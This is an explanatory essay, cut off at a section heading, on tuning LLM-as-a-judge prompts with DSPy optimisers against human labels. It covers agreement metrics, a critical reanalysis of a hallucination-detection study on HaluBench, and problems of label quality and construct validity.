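# Extending automated LLM evaluation from hallucination to reasoning, toxicity and social bias

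## How a judge is tuned to match human labels

Large language models (LLMs) produce far more text than people can check by hand, so developers often have another language model check it. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer writes a prompt that states a criterion, attaches the output, and asks the model for a verdict or a score. These judges grade chatbot replies for politeness, factual support, toxicity and many other qualities. They are fast and fairly cheap, but their verdicts often differ from the ones people would give.

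One way to tune a judge is to collect human verdicts on a sample of outputs and let an algorithm adjust the judge's prompt until it matches them more often. Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms*, did this for hallucinations, meaning answers that add to or contradict the document they are meant to be based on. They found that their best tuned judges agreed with people somewhat more often than the untuned one, and proposed extending the technique to reasoning, toxicity and bias.

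The procedure needs only a few terms. An item, $x$, is the thing under judgment; for Sarmah and colleagues it was a document and an answer based on it. The label, $y$, is the human verdict on that item, and the procedure treats it as the answer the judge should give. The judge is a language model with a prompt $p$, and $J_p(x)$ is its verdict on $x$. Labels can be categories (Sarmah and colleagues had "Pass" for a faithful answer and "Fail" for a hallucinated one) or scores, say from 1 to 5. Tuning the prompt means looking for the one with the highest average agreement on $n$ labelled items:

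$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(J_p(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $m$ is a metric that compares one verdict with one label. If $m$ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the average is the share of labels the judge reproduces. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, give the same objective for any program built from language-model calls. They explain that nobody can solve it exactly, because a prompt can be any string and they assume no access to the model's internals. So the optimiser, the algorithm that proposes changes to the judge and keeps those that score best, has to try prompts and count matches.

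Some prompts will match the labels by luck. If a judge did no better than a coin toss with each of twenty prompts, there would still be about a two in three chance that at least one prompt matched eight or more labels out of ten. Developers therefore split their labelled items into a training set for the optimiser to learn from, a validation set for comparing candidates or settings, and a test set kept aside until the end. Agreement on the test set is the figure worth reporting. Sarmah and colleagues divided 1,500 items into 750, 375 and 375.

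### One round by hand

In this example, the document is a museum notice that reads, "Open 10 to 5, Tuesday to Sunday. Tickets 8 euros. Children under 12 free." A judge gets ten answers based on the notice, with the instruction "Decide whether the answer is faithful to the document." The answers and verdicts are invented.

| Answer | Label | First verdict | Verdict after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
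| It opens at 10. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It closes at 6. | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A ticket costs 8 euros. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It is closed on Mondays. | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| A ten-year-old gets in free. | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Tickets cost 8 euros, audio guide included. | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Children under 12 pay half. | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The hours are 10 to 5. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
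| It opens on Sundays, the quietest day. | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| It opens at 10. Enjoy your visit! | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

With the first prompt, the judge matches the human labels on six of ten answers. It wrongly fails two answers that follow from the notice without repeating its words, and wrongly passes two that combine a true statement with an invented one. A person or model reviewing these errors might write: "Pass an answer that follows from the document by simple inference. Fail an answer if any detail in it is missing from the document, even if the rest is right." The new instruction corrects all four errors but introduces another, because the judge now fails an answer for adding good wishes that aren't in the notice. The score still rises to nine out of ten, so an optimiser would keep the revision and continue from there. Only a test on unseen items would show how much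 of the gain is real.

Real projects can be nearly this small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 20 labelled items and evaluated on another 10. Its alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With only ten evaluation items, a few changed scores may account for that gain.

### The optimisers

The five main optimisers come with DSPy, an open-source Python framework for programs built on language models. Some change the instruction, some add solved examples to the prompt, and some do both.

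The simplest method is to add examples to the prompt. The drug-discovery judge got its gain from an optimiser that picks labelled items at random and adds them to the prompt, without any search. According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, BootstrapFewShot instead runs a copy of the judge on the training items. Whenever the copy's verdict passes the metric, the whole run (the item, any reasoning the model wrote, and the verdict) becomes an example for the final prompt. Before each run, the optimiser removes that item from the copy's examples so that the answer isn't in its prompt. A variant repeats the process on shuffled data and keeps the best-scoring set of examples. If the metric checks only the verdict, a run that reached the right label by bad reasoning also passes, and the judge is then given that reasoning as an example to follow.

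*INSTAJUDGE* (Jang and Silavong, 2025) avoids the problem by using only human-written examples. It draws several sets of these examples, each with roughly the same mix of labels as the training data, and picks the set on which the untuned judge makes the most errors. In four business applications, combining this with instruction tuning improved agreement by 64% on average over an untuned judge, compared with 36% for tuning instructions and examples in the usual way.

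MIPROv2 searches over instructions and examples together. It first bootstraps several sets of examples. Then a language model drafts several instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program, the bootstrapped examples and a random tip such as "be concise". DSPy describes the last step as a series of trials, each of which pairs an instruction with a set of examples and scores the pair on a small batch of validation items. A statistical model uses the scores so far to choose which pairs to try next, and every few trials the optimiser scores the pair with the best average on the full validation set. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that examples often brought the largest gains, but that instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules. Many labelling policies consist of such rules (for example, "an insult counts unless the speaker is quoting it").

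COPRO changes only the instruction. By default, a model writes nine rewordings of the original, and the optimiser scores all ten on the whole training set. It then gives the model a list of past attempts with their scores and asks for ten more, for three rounds in total. DSPy's code passes on the scores but not the items they were based on. In the museum case, the model would see that the first instruction scored 60%, but not the items about Mondays or audio guides.

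The GEPA optimiser, as Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *GEPA*, runs a prompt on a handful of training items and collects the outputs, the scores and any written feedback. A "reflection" model reads these and writes a revised prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same items, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* warns that a score alone is poor feedback because the reflection model never sees the specific reasons for a failure. Human annotators' written explanations of their labels can supply those reasons.

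GEPA also chooses which prompt to revise next in an unusual way. For each validation item, it records which prompts did best. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every item, then draws at random from the rest, with better odds for prompts that lead on more items. One prompt may be good at catching invented details and another at accepting paraphrases, and this rule keeps both as candidates. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. When Agrawal and colleagues always revised the top-scoring prompt instead of drawing at random, the average gain over four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The tasks included question answering and fact verification, but not judging.

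SIMBA looks for items on which the judge is erratic. It runs the judge several times on each item in a training batch, 32 items by default, and ranks the items by the gap between the best and worst results. For items near the top, it either adds a successful run to the prompt as an example or has a model write a rule. It tests the new versions on the same batch, then moves on to the next batch, and chooses the final version using the full training set. DSPy's code ranks items that the judge gets wrong every time last, so a labelling convention that the judge always misreads may never get a rule.

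No optimiser is best in every setting. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) ran 23 configurations of five tuning methods on two judge models, and only two configurations were on the Pareto frontier of error and cost for both models. Optimisers also need different amounts of data. DSPy's guidance is to use plain bootstrapping for around 10 examples and MIPROv2 for 200 or more, to prevent overfitting. MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, requires at least 10 human-labelled items to tune a judge with SIMBA and recommends a mix of positive and negative labels.

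Soft prompt tuning leaves the model's weights frozen and learns a short sequence of numerical vectors that don't correspond to words and are placed in front of the text. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to judges. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in response to a score and usually needs many more runs. In the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, it used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used about 7,000 at most.

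### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. For the museum judge, it was 0.6 and then 0.9. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 chatbot replies are toxic. Judge A passes every reply and has an accuracy of 0.95. Judge B catches four of the five toxic replies but wrongly flags six acceptable ones, for an accuracy of 0.93. An optimiser that uses accuracy as its metric would select Judge A, even though it catches no toxic replies.

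Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving the rare class as much weight as the common one. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for a class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the judge identifies. Judge A's F1 is 0 for toxic replies and 0.97 for acceptable ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.49. Judge B's scores are 0.53 and 0.96, for a macro-F1 of 0.75.

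Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the accuracy, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans assigned their verdicts at random while keeping their overall rates of each verdict. Since Judge A passes every output and 95% of the human labels are passes, $p_e$ is 0.95 and kappa is 0. Judge B has a kappa of 0.5. The museum judge's kappa rises from 0.17 to 0.80, and the low starting value means that its first six matches were only slightly more than expected by chance.

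Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it also handles any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, where 1 versus 5 counts as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5. It equals $1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives about 0, and a negative value means that the judge does worse than chance. Janusko and colleagues found an alpha of −0.54 for one Llama model's toxicity scores. Reversing the scores raised it to 0.39, so the model had partly reversed the five-point scale.

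For numerical scores, mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human label, so lower is better. This measure can also mislead when some ratings are rare. Both Dresden studies, one by Janusko and colleagues and the other by Kleinkop and colleagues, use FairBotBench, a set of shop-chatbot conversations that people rated from 1 to 5. Most of its toxicity ratings are 4 or 5, the harmless end, so a judge that always answered 5 would seldom be off by more than a point.

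Annotators also disagree with one another, so Kleinkop and colleagues advise comparing a judge's agreement with human labels to the annotators' agreement with one another. All of these figures measure agreement with labels, which differs from both validity (whether the verdict measures the property it is said to measure) and reliability (whether the judge repeats its verdict when nothing relevant has changed).

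### Two meanings of "bias"

Social bias is stereotyping or unequal treatment of groups of people in a model's outputs. A developer can ask a judge to look for it, just as for toxicity. Judging bias is a systematic error by the judge, caused by features irrelevant to the criterion. A judge may favour an answer because of its place in the order, its length or its fluency, or because a model from the judge's own family wrote it. Most papers on "bias in LLM judges" study judging bias, so their results are little help in determining whether a judge can recognise a stereotype. Kleinkop and colleagues use "bias" in both senses. Their review of earlier work covers order, length and self-preference, while their benchmark has people score chatbot replies for bias.

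Jang and Silavong use "judgment bias" in a further sense, to mean how strict or lenient a grader is, whether the grader is a person or a model. Their software is meant to copy the strictness or leniency of human graders. Any tuning to labels does this to some degree, so a judge that learns from strict annotators will tend to become strict. Social bias and judging bias can also coincide. If a toxicity judge flags harmless posts because they mention a minority group, it is both relying on an irrelevant feature and treating groups unequally.

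## The hallucination study behind the proposal

The proposal to extend judge tuning to new subjects comes in a short paragraph at the end of the paper by Sarmah and colleagues, who work at the investment firm BlackRock. They write that the DSPy techniques "can also scale to address other critical evaluation tasks". They list "bias" next to toxicity, so they probably mean social bias. All their experiments concern hallucination, so none tests the idea. The proposal therefore depends on how well tuning worked for hallucination and how closely reasoning, toxicity and social bias resemble it.

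### The experiment

The data came from HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 items. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) at Patronus AI introduced it in *Lynx*. Each item has a passage, a question about it, an answer, and a Pass or Fail label. The items come from six older datasets. HaluEval has general questions about Wikipedia passages, PubMedQA and CovidQA cover medical research, and FinanceBench covers company accounts. DROP has reading problems that require counting or comparison, and RAGTruth has answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages.

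Sarmah and colleagues dropped every item whose answer had three tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), because such short answers give a judge too little to check. They drew 1,500 of the remaining 9,616 items, keeping the proportions of the six sources and the two labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was faithful to the document. They gave it the document and the answer but not the question, because they wanted to assess faithfulness separately from the question's meaning.

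They tuned this judge with six optimisers. BootstrapFewShot, its random-search variant, MIPROv2 and COPRO are familiar from the previous section. Another variant of BootstrapFewShot chooses its examples with a search library called Optuna, and KNN few-shot picks the eight labelled examples most similar to each new item. For comparison, Sarmah and colleagues also ran two ready-made faithfulness checkers, RAGAS and DeepEval. These are the results on the 375 test items:

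| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untuned | 80.91 | 0.8091 | 0.8019 | 0.8125 |
| GPT-4o in DSPy, untuned | 82.13 | 0.792 | 0.2267 | 0.8008 |
| BootstrapFewShot | 81.60 | 0.760 | 0.3886 | 0.7868 |
| BootstrapFewShot, random search | 84.00 | 0.816 | 0.8115 | 0.8197 |
| BootstrapFewShot, Optuna | 85.60 | 0.8053 | 0.8006 | 0.8092 |
| MIPROv2 | 85.87 | 0.8187 | 0.4082 | 0.8248 |
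| KNN few-shot | 83.47 | 0.7754 | 0.3883 | 0.7844 |
| COPRO | 82.13 | 0.792 | 0.2267 | 0.8008 |
| RAGAS | 61.60 | 0.616 | 0.5663 | 0.6074 |
| DeepEval | 61.60 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The main result is the rise in accuracy from 80.91% to 85.87% with MIPROv2. The lead over RAGAS and DeepEval is much larger, but it is weak evidence about the effect of tuning. RAGAS splits an answer into statements and scores the share that the document supports, and Sarmah and colleagues used the default cut-off of 0.5. An answer with two supported statements and an invented one would score 0.67 and pass, though it is a hallucination by HaluBench's definition. Sarmah and colleagues acknowledge that the default may not suit this data. DeepEval's three F1 scores also match its scores on FinanceBench alone, so that row is probably a copying error.

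### How large the gain was

With 375 test items, chance alone can move a judge's accuracy by a few points. The standard error of MIPROv2's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8587\times 0.1413}{375}}\approx 0.018$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points in either direction. The untuned judge's margin is about 4 points. If the two judges had graded separate samples, the difference of 5.0 points would have a margin of 5.3, so it could just about be luck.

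In fact the judges graded the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. How much more depends on how often their verdicts differed, which Sarmah and colleagues don't report. A five-point gain means about 19 more correct verdicts. That would be significant at the 5% level if the judges disagreed on fewer than about 90 items, for instance if tuning corrected 50 verdicts and spoiled 31.

There are other reasons to expect a smaller gain in practice. MIPROv2 had the best test score of six optimisers, so luck probably helped it. Also, 1.2 points of the improvement came before any tuning, when GPT-4o ran inside DSPy with the framework's standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning. MIPROv2 then added 3.7 points, or 14 items. COPRO's scores match the untuned DSPy judge's in every column, so it probably kept the instruction it started with.

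Weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size, rose only 1.2 points with MIPROv2, from 0.8125 to 0.8248, while accuracy rose 5.0 points. The two gains shouldn't differ this much.

### Accuracy and F1 disagree

When a judge gives one verdict per item, accuracy and micro-F1 are equal. Micro-F1 pools counts across classes, so each wrong verdict adds one false positive for the class the judge chose and one false negative for the correct class. Pooled precision and recall therefore both equal the share of correct verdicts, which is the accuracy.

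Accuracy and micro-F1 match for untuned GPT-4o and RAGAS but differ for all seven judges that ran in DSPy. For MIPROv2, accuracy corresponds to 322 correct verdicts out of 375, and micro-F1 corresponds to 307.

The results by source support the lower figure. Sarmah and colleagues don't give the number of test items from each source, so the counts below are inferred from the fractions (0.9677, for example, is 30 out of 31).

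| Source | Test items | Right, untuned GPT-4o | Right, MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 252 | 200 (of 249) | 202 |
| PubMedQA | 39 | 32 | 36 |
| RAGTruth | 35 | 32 | 29 |
| CovidQA | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| DROP | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| FinanceBench | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 375 | 301 (of 372) | 307 |

Three HaluEval items seem to be missing from the untuned judge's results, perhaps because a program couldn't read its outputs. If they are missing, the best optimiser gained only six correct verdicts. The share of correct verdicts rose by about one percentage point, from 0.8091 to 0.8187, which is well within the margin of error.

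The tuned judge did worse on two sources, with micro-F1 falling from 0.9677 to 0.9032 on CovidQA and from 0.9143 to 0.8228 on RAGTruth. These drops amount to two items on CovidQA and about three on RAGTruth, too few to mean much alone. Still, all five tuned judges with published results by source scored below untuned GPT-4o on both datasets. Sarmah and colleagues nevertheless list CovidQA among the sources that benefited most.

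They also suggest that the optimisers may have favoured examples from sources the judge already handled well over harder ones. The counts don't fit that explanation, because MIPROv2 did worse on the two sources where GPT-4o had been strongest and better on DROP, where GPT-4o had been weakest. Drawing examples from every source during tuning, as they propose, may still be sensible.

The macro-F1 column has a different problem. MIPROv2's macro-F1 is 0.4082, about half its weighted F1. Both are averages of the same class scores, so a gap that wide is hard to explain with only two classes. It is easy to explain if the scoring program found four classes and gave two of them an F1 of zero:

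$$\frac{F_{\text{Pass}}+F_{\text{Fail}}+0+0}{4}=0.4082\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{F_{\text{Pass}}+F_{\text{Fail}}}{2}\approx 0.816$$

The corrected average is close to the weighted F1 of 0.8248. The same correction raises the untuned DSPy judge's score from 0.2267 to 0.793, assuming seven classes, five of them spurious. The extra classes were probably malformed outputs, such as a full sentence where the program expected "Pass" or "Fail". They don't affect weighted F1 because no item truly belongs to them. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, as Sarmah and colleagues don't mention extra classes.

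Malformed outputs might also explain part of the gap between accuracy and micro-F1, if DSPy's scorer accepted them and the F1 program didn't. They can't explain all of it, because the random-search and Optuna judges have normal macro-F1 scores, but their micro-F1 implies 9 and 19 fewer correct verdicts than their accuracy does.

Sarmah and colleagues base their main interpretation on macro-F1. They write that untuned GPT-4o has a low score, take this as a sign that it struggles with the rarer class, and credit the optimisers with correcting it. But in their table, untuned GPT-4o has a macro-F1 of 0.8019, second only to the random-search judge. The untuned DSPy judge is the one with the low score, probably because of formatting.

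### What the HaluBench labels record

Sarmah and colleagues describe HaluBench's labels as human-annotated, but for most items the label follows from how the answer was produced. For DROP, FinanceBench, CovidQA and PubMedQA, Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o subtly change some correct answers to make them wrong, and labelled the altered answers Fail. Experts then checked 50 items from each of these four sources, with an agreement of 0.94. They didn't check HaluEval, which supplied two thirds of the test items.

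ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's hallucinated answers on request, and Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) caution in *HaluEval* that such samples still need quality control. Only RAGTruth, which makes up 35 of the 375 test items, consists of answers that models gave in the normal way and that people then checked for hallucinations.

Hallucinations written deliberately for a benchmark can differ in style from correct answers. Patronus and the data-mapping company Nomic plotted HaluBench's answers by similarity of meaning, without the documents or questions. In the HaluEval part, answers with the same label clustered together. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* concludes that a classifier could do well on that part using only the answer text, and reports no such pattern in the parts that Patronus made. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers also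 tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and in its own data.

An optimiser that feeds labelled examples to a judge could teach it shortcuts like these. There is little sign that MIPROv2 did this, since its HaluEval results barely changed. But a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a judge compares answers with documents.

Leaving out the question caused a further mismatch. Ravi and colleagues define an answer as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it as an answer to the question. In one of their examples, the document is a report of an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the hallucinated answer is "Rams". Without the question, that answer doesn't contradict the document. The length filter would have removed this item, but a longer answer can have the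 same problem.

Ravi and colleagues did show the question to their judges. Untuned GPT-4o averaged 86.5% across the six sources, slightly above the best tuned judge's score without the question. The items and weighting differed, so this is only a hint, but restoring the question might have helped as much as tuning did.

### Tuned judges in later studies

Later work found mixed results from tuning a judge to detect hallucinations. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) started with a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge and a carefully handwritten prompt. They added three examples that the judge had got wrong, then had Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool rewrite the result. This tuning is lighter than DSPy's because it doesn't search repeatedly against labels. F1 for hallucinations rose from 0.825 to 0.843 on HaluEval but fell on three benchmarks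 with naturally occurring hallucinations. It dropped from 0.617 to 0.538 on RAGTruth, from 0.694 to 0.670 on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, and very slightly on the small Dolly dataset.

The rewritten judge did worse on RAGTruth because it raised more false alarms. It caught 96% of hallucinations, up from 86%, but only 37% of its flags were correct, down from 48%. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model on labelled data. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth, which again suggests that HaluEval's hallucinations are unusually easy to detect.

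Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of imperfect labels. Careful labels for TRIVIA+ were hard to get. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so several people labelled each item. When they replaced these test labels with an LLM's, the apparent F1 of the judge with three examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, because the same judge agreed with another language model more than with people. Noise in the training labels did much less harm to judges of this kind, which use only a few examples.

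*Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) reports a larger gain from using DSPy to tune judges of code written with Pandas, a Python library for data analysis. Adding examples to a detailed prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 64% to 82%. With Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, the best F1 was 83.3%, up from 75.6%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the starting prompt. With a bare instruction, GPT-4o-mini was right 37.3% of the time. MIPROv2's rewording raised that to 74%, still below the detailed prompt with examples. The hallucinations were again synthetic, and GPT-4o-mini generated them, so one of the judges was tested on its own errors. They were also programming faults, such as syntax errors and unreachable code, which are quite unlike a claim that a document doesn't support.

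Jang and Silavong used human labels on real business data at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. Their GPT-4o judges scored 11 qualities, including the accuracy of topic labels on customer conversations and the helpfulness of answers. The average improvement of 64% mentioned earlier is relative, and nearly half of it comes from two comparisons that started with very low correlations with human scores. One correlation rose from 0.045 to 0.261, a relative gain of 480%, and the other rose from 0.093 to 0.328. The average over the other 20 comparisons is about 34%, which is still a substantial gain and covers more than one kind of judgment.

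Tuning didn't help with judging whether retrieved documents were sufficient to answer a question, which was the quality closest to hallucination detection. In DSPy the correlation was 0.395 before tuning and at most 0.385 after. Jang and Silavong suspect this was because the inputs were long, averaging 6,100 tokens. On a public test where the judge picks the better of two answers, their best method raised accuracy on knowledge questions from 0.361 to 0.565, but accuracy fell in mathematics and didn't change in coding. The optimiser had 30 training items for knowledge and only six each for mathematics and coding, so the results in those two subjects may reflect a lack of data more than a limit of tuning.

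### One word for several kinds of error

"Hallucination" can be defined by more than one criterion. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two that researchers often confuse. Under reference faithfulness, any claim that the reference text doesn't support is a hallucination. Under factual correctness, a claim is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. If Sunday is a museum's quietest day but the reference doesn't mention this, the answer "It opens on Sundays, the quietest day" is a hallucination only under reference faithfulness.

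In the study, one person labeled 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person independently labeled 300 of them. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.808, but automated methods agreed with people much less. For most combinations of judge and answering model, a prompt that asked about factual correctness matched the human labels better than one that asked about faithfulness, and it raised fewer false alarms. Tuning might find such a wording automatically, but the result would depend on the criterion used for the labels. A judge tuned on faithfulness labels would learn to reject true additions, which is an error when the aim is factual correctness.

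In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested untuned judges on 9,852 items covering five types of hallucination. They compared gpt-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, with five "decision models", which are much cheaper and return only a fixed verdict with a probability. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of acceptable items passed. On claims that a source document contradicts or doesn't support, gpt-6-sol scored 82.7% and a decision model called jev scored 82.5%. On violations of explicit instructions, gpt-6-sol scored 78.9% and jev scored 61.8%. The types came from different datasets, so some of the differences between types may be due to the data.

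Models with similar scores could also make different kinds of errors. On the document-based items, the decision model pplx scored almost the same as gpt-6-sol. pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of acceptable answers, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Of the two, gpt-6-sol would better suit a developer who wants to catch as many invented claims as possible, and pplx one who wants few false alarms.

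The judges' stated confidence only moderately predicted their errors, and gpt-6-sol made 69% of its mistakes with a confidence of at least 0.9. Liu and colleagues still improved the decision models by passing the least certain items to a second or third model. This added 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five types, but only 0.7 points on instruction violations and nothing on logical inconsistency, where a response contradicts itself. Part of the logical inconsistency data was step-by-step reasoning in which people had marked the contradictions, and jev missed 81% of those.

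## Six assumptions behind the extension

Nothing in the tuning procedure refers to hallucination. An optimiser needs items, labels and a metric, and a developer can collect those for toxicity as well as for faithfulness. This is probably why Sarmah and colleagues expected the technique to extend, though they don't spell out an argument. But a developer who tunes a toxicity judge wants to know how toxic a model's outputs are, and better agreement with labels helps only if several other things are true. The proposal needs at least six premises:

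1. The judge's input contains everything the verdict depends on. If two cases look identical to the judge, the right verdict on both is the same.
2. Each item has one right label, and careful people who understand the criterion converge on it.
3. The judge model can perform the check once its prompt explains the task well.
4. The property belongs to single outputs, so the average of the verdicts is the quantity the developer wants to know.
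5. A judge that agrees better with labels it hasn't seen is a more valid measure of the property.
6. The data, the standard behind the labels and the judge model stay as they were during tuning.

Hallucination meets the premise about single outputs. It meets the other five only partly.

### What the judge sees

A judge checking an answer against a document may also need the question, because some statements make no sense without their context. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 public benchmarks for checking statements against documents. They first had a language model read each statement alone, and discarded about 42% of the examples because the model found the statement ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" refers to. A user who had asked the question would know, but a judge given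 only the document and the answer, as in the BlackRock experiment, has to guess.

Some answers also depend on general knowledge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of a news story that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket in 1986. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary is right, but only someone who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket can tell. Ding and colleagues call a sentence "Out-Dependent" when the document implies it only in combination with outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences in their model-written summaries were of this kind.

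A large language model's training data probably covers the green jacket, so the missing fact may do no harm. It is less clear whether the judge should use that fact, because the prompt that Sarmah and colleagues started from forbids new information "beyond the context provided in the DOCUMENT", and careful readers could disagree about whether the Masters wins are new.

### Whether people converge on a label

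People agree about most hallucinations. For a part of *HaluEval* that isn't in HaluBench, three people labelled each ChatGPT reply to a set of general requests. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.811 on 5,000 replies. This is high, but the researchers had chosen the thirty labellers for agreeing with the researchers' own labels in a trial.

Seo and colleagues found more problems in published labels. Of the 1,749 items left after filtering, they checked by hand the 344 on which at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three LLM judges accepted. They concluded that 117 items (6.7% of the 1,749) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The true numbers may be higher, because they didn't check the items where all four models agreed with the label. In the hand check, two people's first decisions matched on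 only 52.4% of the 344 items.

Errors of this size can change which judge looks best. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, ranked second before the cleaning and fifth after it. The errors also matter for tuning because an optimiser treats every label as correct. On an ambiguous item, it rewards the judge for following whatever convention that benchmark's annotators used.

### What the model can do

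A better prompt can specify which check to perform, which is often the information a model lacks. When Seo and colleagues added nine examples they had written by hand to the prompts of 12 language models, 11 of the models improved. They suspect that the examples help by showing some of the edge cases in fact-checking, which a short instruction can't fully cover.

Other failures come from the check itself. On TRIVIA+, F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 for every hallucination detector that Chen and colleagues tested when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters. In the BlackRock experiment, the best tuned judge still failed on five of the twelve counting and comparison problems from DROP. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would probably do better, but more because of the model than the prompt. Changing a model's weights can also add ability. Seo and colleagues trained a small fact-checking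 model on synthetic examples that require several steps of inference, and it improved on benchmarks that require multi-step inference.

### What an average means

Whether an answer about the museum's opening hours is faithful doesn't depend on what the model told other visitors. A developer can therefore judge each answer separately and report the share judged unfaithful as the hallucination rate, after correcting for the judge's errors.

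The developer must decide what counts as one output. Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were hallucinations. Summaries in their data average five sentences. If errors were independent, $1-0.94^5$, or about 27%, of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one. A judge tuned on whole summaries would estimate this higher rate for the same model.

### Agreement and validity

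In psychology and political science, a construct is the property that a test is meant to measure. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. Random errors make a test less reliable, and systematic errors make it less valid. A judge that failed every answer over fifty words would be perfectly reliable, but it would measure length instead of the intended construct.

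In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to LLM judges. They argue that researchers have adopted such judges too quickly, mostly on the evidence that their scores correlate with an existing measure of the same construct, usually human ratings (convergent validity). A hallucination judge should also catch both contradictions and additions (content validity), and it shouldn't mark an answer down for clumsy prose (discriminant validity). Its scores should predict consequences of hallucination, such as how many errors users later find (predictive validity).

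Convergent validity is also only as good as the human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues give SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries, as one example. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. Later studies had judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, with scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or omitted the definition of fluency. When such a judge's scores correlate with the human ones, it isn't clear what the two have in common.

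A little arithmetic shows how far wrong labels can mislead. Suppose verdicts are Pass or Fail, a judge matches a share $A$ of the labels, and a share $L$ of the labels are right. If $A+L$ is at least 1, the judge's true accuracy $C$ can lie anywhere in this range:

$$A+L-1\ \le\ C\ \le\ 1-|A-L|$$

With 7% of labels wrong and 86% agreement, the judge's true accuracy is between 79% and 93%. It is lowest if the judge reproduces every wrong label and highest if it disagrees with all of them. Tuning could even raise agreement while lowering accuracy. For example, an untuned judge that agrees with 81% of the labels, none of them wrong, has an accuracy of 88%. If tuning changes only its answers on wrong labels, so that it now reproduces wrong labels making up 5% of the total, agreement rises to 86% and accuracy falls to 83%. This is an extreme case, but we can't rule it out from agreement alone.

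Even when the labels are correct, a judge can score well for the wrong reason, as on HaluEval when an answer's wording gives its label away. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) measured this shortcut in HaluBench using AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing. Answer length alone scored 0.720 on the whole benchmark and 0.970 on the HaluEval part, where most faithful answers are short names and most hallucinated ones are long sentences. A simple classifier that read the answer but not the document scored 0.842 on the whole benchmark. *PARALLAX* (2026) likewise got 0.98 on HaluEval from text alone. The BlackRock length filter would have removed many of the short names, so the strength of the shortcut in that sample is unknown.

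### Two tests of a valid judge

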